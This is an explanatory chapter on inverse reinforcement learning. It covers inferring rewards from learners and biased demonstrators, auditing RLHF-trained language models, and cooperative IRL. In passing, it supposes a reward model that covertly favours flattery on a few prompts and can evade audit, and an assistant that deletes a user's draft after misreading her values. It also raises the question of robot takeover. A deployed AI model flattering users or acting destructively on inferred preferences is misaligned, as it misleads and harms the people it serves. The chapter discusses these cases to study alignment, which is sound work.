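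## What if the agent being watched is still learning?

The methods described so far treat all of a demonstrator's recordings as samples of one fixed policy. Feature expectations are averages over recordings, and a likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded actions, so both require that a single policy produced the data. This assumption is reasonable for an expert, because the best policy stays the same in an unchanging environment, but people often demonstrate tasks that are new to them.

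Suppose an agent chooses between A and B a hundred times. It picks A in 40 of its first 50 choices and B in 45 of its last 50. In total, it picks A 45 times and B 55 times, so the soft-optimal model estimates that B is worth ln(55/45), or about 0.20, more than A. Using only the last 50 choices, the estimate is ln 9, or about 2.20. If the agent was learning that it prefers B, the estimate from all 100 choices is about eleven times too small.

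One remedy is to discard people's early choices, or to let them practise before recording begins. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, note that researchers commonly let people practise first. But early mistakes are also evidence. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, give the example of a driver learning a new circuit. She gets into dangerous situations that an expert would never enter, and an observer can see what she learns to avoid.

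### Inferring the reward from an improvement

In *Learning from a Learner* (2019), Jacq, Geist and colleagues introduce the problem with a story. Alice learns a board game by playing against her grandfather, while her friend Bob, who doesn't speak their language, watches. Bob has to work out the aim of the game from how Alice's play improves, and he wants to play better than both of them.

The method assumes that the learner improves by a particular rule, soft policy improvement. The learner works out the value Q₁(s, a) of taking each action once and then carrying on with its present policy, π₁. (This value includes a bonus for randomness.) Its next policy, π₂, applies the soft-optimal choice rule to these values, with α setting the amount of randomness. If the learner repeats this step often enough, it becomes soft-optimal. An observer who knows both policies, the dynamics, γ and α can run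 the step backwards:

r̄(s, a) = α ln π₂(a | s) + αγ E[ KL(π₁(· | s′) ‖ π₂(· | s′)) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy at the next state has changed and is zero if it hasn't. Jacq and colleagues prove that r̄ differs from the learner's reward only by potential shaping.

In the two rooms, suppose α is 1 and the learner starts by pressing "stay" 90% of the time. It will probably remain for a while in whichever room it enters next, so being in the right-hand room is worth 3.57 more than being in the left-hand one. After one improvement, the learner therefore heads for the right-hand room 96% of the time, although a soft-optimal demonstrator with the same reward would do so only 71% of the time. An observer who mistakes the learner's policy for a finished one, and assumes that the reward depends only on the room, will estimate the difference in reward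 as 3.57 instead of the true value of 1.

The formula gives −0.01 for each press that leads right and −0.91 for each that leads left. This is the shaped reward that failed the button swap, shifted by 0.01, but it has the right size. If the reward depends only on the room, removing the shaping gives the correct difference of 1.

Usually the observer has only recordings from each stage of learning. Jacq and colleagues then proceed as follows:

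1. Fit a policy to the recordings from each stage, and estimate how much it changed from one stage to the next.
2. Use the formula to compute a reward for each change.
3. Look for one reward that agrees with all of these, allowing a separate shaping term for each change. Start the search from a reward that simply imitates the last stage.

They first tested the formula on a small grid, giving the observer the exact versions of a random policy and the learner's first improvement on it. The improved policy scored 0.72, and an agent trained on the inferred reward scored 5.68, the highest possible. They then gave the observer 1,000 recorded moves per stage instead and varied how the learner learned.

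| How the learner improved | Changes observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer assumed soft policy improvement throughout, with the wrong value of α, and still beat three of the four learners. It scored slightly lower than the Q-learning agent, but the gap was smaller than the variation between runs.

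The researchers also tested the observer with four simulated bodies, on a scale where 0 is the performance of the learner's first observed policy and 1 that of its last. The observer scored 1.54 on a reaching task, 1.40 with the half-cheetah and 1.53 with the ant. With a one-legged hopper it scored −0.99, far worse than where the learner had begun. The researchers suspect that the hopper fell over so often early in training that the inferred reward came to favour lying on the ground. They stopped the learner early and gave the observer two million further steps of practice, so a score above 1 shows that the inferred reward was useful for further training, but not that the observer would beat a learner who was allowed to finish.

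### Learners that follow a gradient

Ramponi and colleagues object that learning is often not steady, since people make mistakes and sometimes get worse before they get better. They assume only that the learner changes its policy's parameters along the gradient, the direction in which its expected return rises fastest. A step in that direction can still lower the return if it overshoots.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, each change in the parameters θ should be

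θ(t + 1) − θ(t) = η(t) · M(t) · w,

where η is the size of the step and M is a table of how much each feature's expected total would change if each parameter rose slightly. The observer looks for the weights that make the squared differences between the two sides as small as possible, which is ordinary linear regression.

Suppose the driver's policy has two parameters, how hard she accelerates and how early she brakes, and the features are speed and bumps. One more unit of acceleration would add 2 to her total for speed and 1 to her total for bumps. One more unit of early braking would take 1 off speed and 3 off bumps. Between two laps, she increases acceleration by 0.1 and early braking by 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the weights must satisfy

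2w_speed + w_bumps = 1 and −w_speed − 3w_bumps = 2,

so the weight on speed is 1 and the weight on bumps is −1. A single change in her driving was enough. If the observer doesn't know the step size, the same change reveals only that the two weights are equal and opposite.

An observer who has only recordings must estimate the parameters by behavioural cloning, estimate M from the same recordings, and then alternate between fitting the step sizes and the weights. Ramponi and colleagues prove that more recordings per stage make the weights more accurate. Their bound also includes a bias from errors in M that watching more stages can't remove, although they saw no sign of it in their experiments.

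On a grid with five kinds of area, the method recovered the weights from one change when recordings were plentiful, and from several changes when there were only five short recordings per stage. It also worked for learners that don't follow a gradient, including Q-learning. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on a gradient-based learner in the same test, and it failed again on the hopper, where the new method found a useful reward. But the hopper comparison favors the new method, because the older one had to fit a neural network, while the new one had to find only the weights for two features that had already been chosen, the distance moved and the squared size of the action.

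### When does it help to treat a person as a learner?

Giles and Chan ask whether a learner reveals more or less about its reward than a demonstrator with a fixed policy. Their learners keep a table of estimated values, update it after each run, and choose actions by the soft-optimal rule from the current estimates. For each candidate reward, the observer simulates a learner with that reward, gives it the recorded experience, and checks how well the simulation predicts the real learner's next action. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to turn these predictions into a posterior over rewards.

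Their simplest example has two buttons, each of which delivers an apple half the time and a banana the other half. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer can't tell from their choices which fruit they like. But if a learner that doesn't know the odds yet gets an apple from the first button and presses it again, it probably likes apples and mistakenly believes that this button is more likely to deliver one.

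Watching a learner can even help an observer tell apart rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Giles and Chan built a problem with four such rewards. A fixed demonstrator gave no information about which was right, but the observer became almost certain of the right one after watching a fairly consistent learner. Their learner starts with every estimate at zero and updates it from the rewards it receives, which shaping changes. Jacq and colleagues' formula leaves the shaping undetermined because their learner computes exact values at every step, so the shaping cancels. To use Giles and Chan's approach, the observer must know where the learner's estimates started, which nobody knows for a person.

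In a five-by-five grid with 25 possible rewards, whether a learner or a fixed demonstrator revealed more about the reward depended on β, the reliability of the demonstrator's choices. The learner revealed more at β = 2, and the fixed demonstrator did at β = 10. In small random problems, a single recording of a learner was less informative than one of a fixed demonstrator, but a set of 200 was more informative. Recordings of a competent demonstrator keep giving clear evidence about the same aspects of the reward, while recordings of a learner give weaker evidence about many different aspects.

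After 181 recordings in the grid at β = 2, an observer who mistook a learner for a fixed demonstrator, or a fixed demonstrator for a learner, gave the true reward a probability barely above the 4% that every reward started with. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong mattered much less. For one learner halfway between two standard rules, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% across most of the range of rules it might have assumed.

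These results support modelling a person as a learner when the task is unfamiliar and their choices are erratic, and recording a practised person when one is available. However, the observer always knew β, and all the demonstrators were simulated, so how closely human learning resembles either rule remains an open question.

### Animals whose goals change

Biologists face a further difficulty because an animal's goals, as well as its skill, can change during an experiment. Bajgar and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ashwood and others as an example of using IRL to understand what motivates mice in a maze. The reason for a shift in behaviour matters in such a study. Suppose the hundred choices at the start of this section came from a mouse, with food at A and water at B. The mouse may have preferred water all along but needed time to find it, or it may have been hungry at first, valuing food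 1.39 more than water, and thirsty later, valuing water 2.20 more than food.

The learning methods above would all produce the first explanation, because they allow the policy to change but hold the reward fixed. A method that let the reward drift freely could always produce the second. The hundred choices are consistent with both, but an experiment might distinguish them. If the mouse goes back to A after a few hours without food, hunger is the better explanation.

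### Language models with a known reward

Nobody can look up a mouse's true reward to check the answer. With a trained machine this is possible, and several groups have tried it on language models. Developers often train these by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score, and further training makes the language model produce answers with higher scores. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from the original model. If the training succeeds completely, then for each prompt

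P_after(answer) = P_before(answer) × exp(R(answer)/α) / Z,

where α is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is therefore visible in the change from one policy to the next, as it was with Alice. Suppose the original model gives a rude reply 80% of the time and a polite one 20%, and training reverses these figures. The polite reply's reward must be higher by α ln 16, or 2.77α. An observer who looked only at the finished model would infer α ln 4, half as much.

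In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. A toxicity classifier supplied the true reward. They then fitted a new reward to score the trained model's non-toxic outputs above the original model's toxic ones, using a margin method with extra penalties for pairs scored in the wrong order. On held-out sentences, the inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger.

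These figures measure agreement with the labels on the sentences, not with the reward used in training. The inferred rewards matched the labels slightly better than the training reward did, so they must have disagreed with it on some sentences. A good toxicity detector would score well on this test even if the training reward had also favoured, say, short answers.

The results for the larger model are another reason for caution. On one set of prompts, training reduced its probability of toxic output only from 23.65% to 22.16%, compared with a drop from 12.38% to 6.71% for the smaller model. Yet the larger model yielded the more accurate reward. The most likely explanation is that a larger model represents sentences better, which helps any classifier built on top of it, regardless of what the model learned in training.

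Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight rewards for the smaller model that classified about equally well, though some mainly punished toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The researchers regard these differences as a strength, since they may reflect the variety of human preferences. But the model was trained with only one classifier, so the differences show how little the model's outputs narrow down the reward.

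### A distribution over a language model's rewards

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) address this ambiguity with Bayesian IRL. They model the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers a language model uses to represent a text, and infer a distribution over the weights. They add the data in rounds and take a narrowing distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. They report that training the original model on the average inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training it on the true reward.

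The distribution can shrink more than the data justify, though, because their approximation treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always occur together, like the bowl and the laptop, so that the data determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the data fix the sum to within about 0.1, the correct standard deviation for each weight is still 0.71. In a simple Gaussian case, an approximation of this kind gives 0.10. An auditor would then be too confident about both weights, which the data have barely constrained.

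In *Learning from Failures*, the same group (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on pairs of answers that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They report that the resulting reward works better for retraining than one from standard IRL.

### How much does 86% agreement show?

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with the true reward. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on each of five known reward models. They then fitted a network to pick out the trained model's answer from among four answers the model gave before training. The best possible network for this task recovers the reward in the formula above, up to scale and a constant for each prompt.

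The inferred and true rewards gave the same answer the higher score in 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs (85.8% on average). The correlation between their rankings was between 0.81 and 0.89. The paper's introduction gives this correlation as at least 0.89 throughout, which the results don't support. The researchers also retrained the original model on each inferred reward. When GPT-4 compared these retrained models with models trained on the true rewards, it chose the retrained ones 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

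This is good evidence that the inferred reward can replace the true one when someone repeats the same training. An engineer would count that as success, but direct preference optimisation is a simpler way to achieve it, because it trains a model on pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward. It also came slightly closer to the original model's average true reward of 4.55, scoring 4.52 compared with 4.41 for training on the inferred reward.

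A high average agreement isn't enough to show what the training rewarded. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't identify the exact reward. At 86% agreement, about one pair in seven is in the wrong order, and the average doesn't show which pairs. Suppose a reward model favours flattery on the 2% of prompts where users ask about their own work, and honest answers on the rest. An inferred reward that always favoured honest answers could still agree with it 98% of the time.

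To look for faults of this kind, the researchers split the inferred reward into thousands of components and search for those unusually active in answers that score well without being good, such as padded ones. The selected components gave a bad answer a higher warning score than an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time. But to select them, the researchers needed perhaps 100 to 500 answers that somebody had already recognised as bad, so somebody would have to notice the flattery before this method could detect it.

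## Can behaviour show what someone values if they do not act rationally?

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting to need two weeks. She loses sleep over it and still hands it in late. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use a case like this to show the problem with assuming that people choose well apart from random slips. On that assumption, the student wanted something close to the long nights and missed deadline she got. A better explanation is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Random slips can't represent this tendency because they aren't biased in one direction.

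A false belief can distort the inferred reward just as badly. Suppose the person carrying the coffee barely minds a spill, giving it a reward of −5, but believes that crossing the rug causes one three times in ten, when the true rate is one in ten. Crossing then seems worth 3.95 to them, against 6.2 for going round, so a soft-optimal person goes round on 90% of trips. An observer who assumes that the person knows the true risk will infer a reward of −35 for a spill, seven times the real figure.

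People are also inconsistent over time. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, they typically choose the $110. When the first date arrives, some take the $100 instead of waiting another day. A constant discount factor γ cannot explain both choices, because it reduces the value by the same proportion for each day of delay. A soft-optimal model would treat the two choices as noise, which would imply that the person hardly cares which sum they get.

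Some people foresee temptation. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulated grids, a small reward lies on the way to a large one. A "naive" agent plans to walk past the small reward, but gives in and stays there. A "sophisticated" agent knows it would give in, so it takes a longer and more dangerous route. An observer who assumes the agent is rational could easily conclude that it dislikes the small reward, when it takes the detour because it finds that reward too attractive.

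If the observer knows the bias, they can correct for it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) builds false beliefs and both kinds of inconsistency into the model of the demonstrator. A known bias can even make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

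But correcting for the wrong bias can do harm. If an assistant program attributes the student's late nights to a weakness for immediate pleasure, it may conclude that she enjoys them and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

### One policy, any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer who doesn't know a person's bias can't infer it together with the reward, however much behaviour they see. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair fits the person's behaviour if p(R) is the policy they follow.

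The argument goes as follows:

1. The observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy. More watching would therefore add nothing.
2. The policy comes from the planner and the reward together, and the observer sees neither of them separately.
3. For every possible reward, some planner produces exactly this policy. The proof is short: take the planner that ignores its input and always returns the policy.
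4. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward at all.

In the two rooms, the demonstrator presses "go" on the left and "stay" on the right. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | What the demonstrator wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | The right room | Always the best button |
| Anti-rational | The left room | Always the worst button |
| Habit | Nothing | A fixed button in each room |

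A robot that accepts the first explanation will take the demonstrator to the room on the right, and one that accepts the second will take them to the room on the left. Under the third, it doesn't matter what the robot does.

Watching a soft-optimal demonstrator in a second environment exposed the wrong reward, but that does not work here. If an electrician swaps the wires, a rational agent that wants the right room and an anti-rational agent that wants the left one will still press the same buttons as each other, as they will in every other environment. The habit could also still explain the behaviour, if it includes a fixed response to each wiring.

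A robot can't protect itself by hedging between possible rewards, either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem which shows that, for every policy, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as any policy could lose under any reward. Suppose one room is worth 1 per step and the other −1, but the robot doesn't know which. If it picks a room at random at each step, it averages 0, which is 1 less per step than if it always chose the better room. The most it could lose is 2 per step, by always choosing the worse room. Favouring either room would increase its loss if that room turned out to be the worse one.

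### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this preference does not help rule out an anti-rational agent, even though that theory sounds contrived. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

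Any pair that fits also yields the policy, since one only has to apply p to R. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But three empty explanations are almost as simple as the policy:

- a planner that always returns the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for the rest;
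- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same reward multiplied by −1.

All three are among the simplest pairs that fit the behaviour. Every pair also has a mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. The mirror image is about as simple as the original, because a program that searches for the smallest number in a list is no longer than one that searches for the largest.

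These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though one could design an odd language in which the true explanation is a single character. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the empty ones. Their evidence is that human bias is complicated to describe. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A full description would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is for each person. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and people's statements about their own values can depend on the order of the questions. This suggests that a reasonable explanation contains information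 that isn't in the policy. Even if the conjecture were false and the true explanation were the simplest of all, its opposite would be about as simple.

### What people add when they judge each other

People infer each other's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the two call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what behaviour is roughly sensible. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. Their theorem therefore does not rule out inferring values, provided that the observer uses such assumptions as well as behaviour.

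An observer can rule out the anti-rational explanation with the modest assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This doesn't rule out the second of the three empty explanations, that the person is perfectly rational and wants to perform each action they take. To rule that out, the observer must also assume something about rewards, for instance that people care about which room they are in rather than which button they press.

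Another reply is to examine the reasoning behind a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may be attracted to him, have concluded from his manner that he holds the winning cards, and want to flatter him by losing. Her call fits both explanations, although the rewards are opposites. If an observer could read Alice's reasoning as a program, the two would look different. If she wanted the money, the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it exceeded one half, whereas if she wanted to lose, it would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call when it fell below one half.

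If Alice is human, an observer could watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting her behaviour already requires normative assumptions. Examining her brain instead would require knowing which brain states represent "chance of winning", and brain states are not labelled.

### Learning how people go wrong

Shah and colleagues accept that the observer needs assumptions and test how well a few weak ones work. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which lets the observer learn how the person plans from many tasks at once. Since an anti-rational planner also satisfies this assumption, they also assume either that the observer knows the true reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

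The planner is a neural network that receives a map and a reward and returns a policy. If the rewards for some tasks are known, the algorithm trains the network on those tasks, then keeps it fixed and searches for the rewards that explain the demonstrations on the other tasks. If no rewards are known, it first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together until the resulting policies match the demonstrations.

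The researchers tried this on random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward. Their 12 simulated demonstrators included overconfident ones, who underestimated the risk of slipping, and short-sighted ones, who saw only nearby rewards. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrated policies. The table shows how much true reward a robot collected using the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. In the last column, an exact calculation that assumes an optimal demonstrator replaces the network.

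| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes soft-optimal | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, assumes near-optimal | Exact, assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive about temptation | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
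| Soft-optimal | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive, with random errors | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |

On average, both learned planners beat both fixed assumptions. Shah and colleagues still call their findings mixed, because the exact calculation did better for every demonstrator that made no random errors, including the biased ones. For these demonstrators, the network's imprecision reduced performance more than the wrong assumption did. But the exact calculation failed badly when demonstrators made random errors, so its advantage depends on a consistency that few people have. The task was also easy to do well on. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator often still ends up on the best square, and a robot that can identify that square can do nearly as well as possible.

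Another result closely matches Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. When the researchers let the network and the rewards adjust to each other without starting from an optimal agent, the robot collected only 2.6% of the maximum reward. It had 8,000 demonstrations but no information that the demonstrators were trying to succeed.

These experiments used only simulated demonstrators, each of which kept the same bias in every grid. A real person's bias may vary with the subject, so that the same person is overconfident about deadlines and too cautious about rugs.

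### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

Every model of human choice is wrong in some respect, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test. Suppose the observer assumes one model of how rewards lead to behaviour, but the person follows another. With unlimited data, the observer arrives at a reward that would produce the person's behaviour under the assumed model. The error is harmless if this reward is always equivalent to the true one.

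Two rewards are equivalent here if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when the rewards differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. By this test, a wrong model of a person is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for some reward equivalent to their own.

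An observer can misjudge how reliably a soft-optimal person chooses and still infer a reward that ranks policies correctly. If the person is twice as sensitive to differences in value as the observer thinks, the observer infers a reward twice as large, which ranks policies in the same order. But this holds only if the whole reward can scale. In the kitchen example, the observer had already fixed the rewards for time and for the table, so the same error would change only the inferred reward for a spill, from −20 to −30.

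*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how bad the other errors are using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. It removes differences due to shaping and scale before comparing the rewards. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Subtracting one reward from the other would not work, because rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same room are close as numbers but lead to opposite behaviour.

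They conclude that a very mild error in the assumed model can cause a very large error in the reward. The two rooms show how this can happen. Suppose the buttons always work, but the observer thinks that each leads to the wrong room one time in a hundred. The demonstrator is soft-optimal and heads for the right room 71% of the time. Under the observer's model, this reward fits perfectly:

| Demonstrator's position | Heading right | Heading left |
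|---|---|---|
| Left room | 98.8 | 9.7 |
| Right room | −1.2 | −90.3 |

A robot with this reward and a correct model of the buttons earns 96.6 by staying on the left and 87.6 by going right and staying there, so it stays on the left. The distance between this reward and the true reward is 1, the largest possible. The large numbers come from potential shaping, which cancels under the observer's model. It doesn't cancel exactly under the correct model, and the remainder outweighs the demonstrator's preference.

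An algorithm designed to select small rewards would not choose this one, but the demonstrations can't rule it out. If the observer can assume that the reward depends only on the room, the same misconception about the buttons has little effect, changing the inferred difference between the rooms from 1 to 1.02.

Errors in the assumed discount factor matter most when rewards are far away. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.98 is indifferent between a reward of 13.3 now and one of 100 in a hundred steps. An observer who assumes 0.99 will infer that the later reward is worth 36. Similarly, someone who saves too little for old age would seem to the observer not to mind much being poor then.

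### Inferring beliefs as well as goals

If false beliefs cause a large share of the errors, an observer can try to infer those beliefs too. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applies this idea to foraging animals. It treats an animal as acting rationally on assumptions about the world that may be wrong. The animal can't see everything that matters, such as whether food is in a closed box, so it assigns a probability to each possibility and updates it as it looks around.

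An observer can see what an animal does and how the world changes, but not what the animal believes. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) defines the task as finding the most probable parameters of the agent's internal model, which describe its reward and the dynamics it assumes. The algorithm trains an agent for each setting of the parameters and picks the setting that makes the recorded actions most probable. It also estimates what the agent believed at each moment. In a 2020 paper with the same title, the method recovered the internal model of a simulated agent whose true parameters the researchers knew.

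Different combinations of beliefs and rewards can still produce the same behaviour. In the kitchen, the choice between the two routes depends only on the believed risk multiplied by how much worse a spill is than reaching the table. A believed risk of 0.3 and a reward of −5 for a spill give 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, and a risk of 0.1 and a reward of −35 give 0.1 × 45 = 4.5. The observer can tell these cases apart by watching how the person acts when the belief changes. If somebody tells the person the true risk, the one who barely minds spills will start crossing on most trips, while the one who dreads them will carry on as before. Such changes are common in tasks where an agent keeps learning about its surroundings.

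Inverse rational control still relies on the strong assumption that people make mistakes because their beliefs are wrong, and never because they reason badly from their beliefs. If a student knows how long papers take and still starts late, the method would attribute to her a false belief she doesn't have.

### When every demonstrator falls short

An observer may be able to infer what people value without knowing what kinds of mistakes they make, if it knows roughly how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* narrowed the set of feasible rewards by adding a novice's demonstrations to an expert's. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* needs no expert. Someone gives an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, and the method keeps only the rewards consistent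 with all these limits.

Suppose three buttons lead to a left room, a right room and an attic, and each step earns the reward of the room entered. The rewards are not negative and add up to 1. Ann splits her time equally between the left and right rooms, and Ben splits his equally between the right room and the attic. An observer knows that each earns, on average, no more than 0.5 per step below the best possible. If only the left room had a reward, Ben would earn 0 instead of 1, so the observer can reject that reward. Ann's behaviour rules out a reward only for the attic in the same way. A reward only for the right room is possible, because both would average 0.5 per step. Their combined behaviour therefore suggests this reward, even though neither acts optimally under it.

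The demonstrations don't single out the true reward, because a reward of 0.6 for the left room and 0.4 for the right is also consistent with them. According to the paper, the remaining error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best behaviour, or if their failings are varied enough that every seriously wrong reward conflicts with at least one of them. The paper also constructs cases in which maximum entropy IRL stays wrong by a fixed amount, while the error of the paper's own method can be made as small as one likes. Maximum entropy IRL tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes.

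The result depends on the stated limits. If somebody had said that Ann falls at most 0.3 short, the observer would have rejected the true reward, under which she falls 0.5 short. The limits also act as a normative assumption. They rule out the anti-rational explanation because somebody has vouched for the demonstrators, and that person must already have some idea of what counts as doing well. For people who are still learning a task, the limit would have to change as they improve.

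### A value or a summary?

A reward may predict a person's behaviour well without being something the person values. Inverse rational control, for example, looks for the best explanation of an animal's behaviour that assumes the animal is rational, and the reward is part of that explanation. The reward can be useful to a biologist even if nothing in the animal's brain corresponds to it.

One common test is whether the reward R predicts behaviour under new conditions, as economists try to do with the Danish car tax. Passing it is good evidence that the model has captured more than past habits, but not that the person wants R rather than −R, because the mirror-image model makes the same predictions everywhere. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the two researchers, compares this with two versions of general relativity that agree on every observation. A physicist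 can use either version without caring which is true, but someone who wants to help a person needs to know which reward is right, because R and −R call for opposite actions.

The empty explanations also rule out failing to live up to one's values, which people expect to be possible. If the student's goal was to do exactly what she did, she made no mistake, and there was nothing to help her with. Someone who says the student wanted to finish on time but misjudged the work is claiming that her behaviour departed from her goal. In discussing economists who infer preferences from choices, Armstrong and Mindermann similarly point out that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't imply wanting to fail. Rawat and Rust's survey assumes rationality in both economics and IRL. A fitted reward can then support claims about welfare, but only to the extent that the assumption holds.

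### A robot that works for somebody else's reward

In all these methods, the person acts as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that observing such behaviour is a poor way for a robot to learn what people want, and that the robot should not simply adopt even a correctly inferred reward as its own. For example, a robot could infer from people's morning behaviour that coffee is rewarding. If it adopted that reward, it would try to get coffee for itself, but people want it to get coffee for them.

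Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore give the robot a fixed goal, which is to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. They describe the situation as a game with two players:

1. At the start, the human knows the reward and the robot has only a probability for each possible reward.
2. At each step, both see the state of the world, and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same payoff, the human's reward for what happened.
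4. The robot sees what the human did and updates its probabilities.

Because the human and the robot share a payoff, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, without anyone having to program teaching or learning as a goal. The researchers prove that, for the best pair of policies, the robot needs to remember only the present state and its current probabilities for what the human values, not the whole history. This makes the game much easier to solve than cooperative games in general, though it is still hard.

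### Why the human should teach

Suppose a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, but the robot at first knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she maximises only the reward from her own turn, she makes two staples and earns 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she earns only 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

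In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. At the upper limit, 92 paperclips are worth as much as 51 of each item. A human acting as an expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. IRL is the robot's best response to a human who acts as an expert, but if the robot uses IRL, the human can do better by acting differently.

The researchers tested this on a simulated navigation task. A human steers a robot around a grid for half of the available time, and the robot then starts from a random square and acts alone. The robot uses maximum entropy IRL. The expert demonstrator heads for the highest reward and stays there. The teaching demonstrator chooses the path τ that maximises

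θ · φ(τ) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) adds up the features along the path, φ_θ is the feature total that the robot would expect from someone with reward weights θ, and η sets how much the human will give up in order to teach. In an example with two areas of high reward, the expert's path showed the robot only one of them, while the teacher visited both.

Across 500 random rewards, with either three or ten features, teaching led to significantly better results on all three measures. The robot lost less reward, and its predicted paths and reward weights were closer to the right ones. Teaching worked best when the robot modelled the human as moderately reliable. A robot learns nothing from the demonstration if it models the human as acting at random, and if it models the human as perfect, many different rewards explain the same path.

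The robot in this experiment wrongly assumed that the human was acting as an expert rather than as a teacher. The error helped because the teacher had access to the robot's model and chose a path to suit it. However, this "human" was a program with exact knowledge of the robot's algorithm and the teacher's own reward. The experiment shows that good teaching would help such a robot, but not that people would teach this way without training.

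### Would a helpful robot take over?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their solution assumes the human and the robot can agree on their policies in advance, which they call clearly infeasible in reality. If the robot expects the human to be teaching but the human is just doing the task, the robot may mistake a detour for a deliberate lesson.

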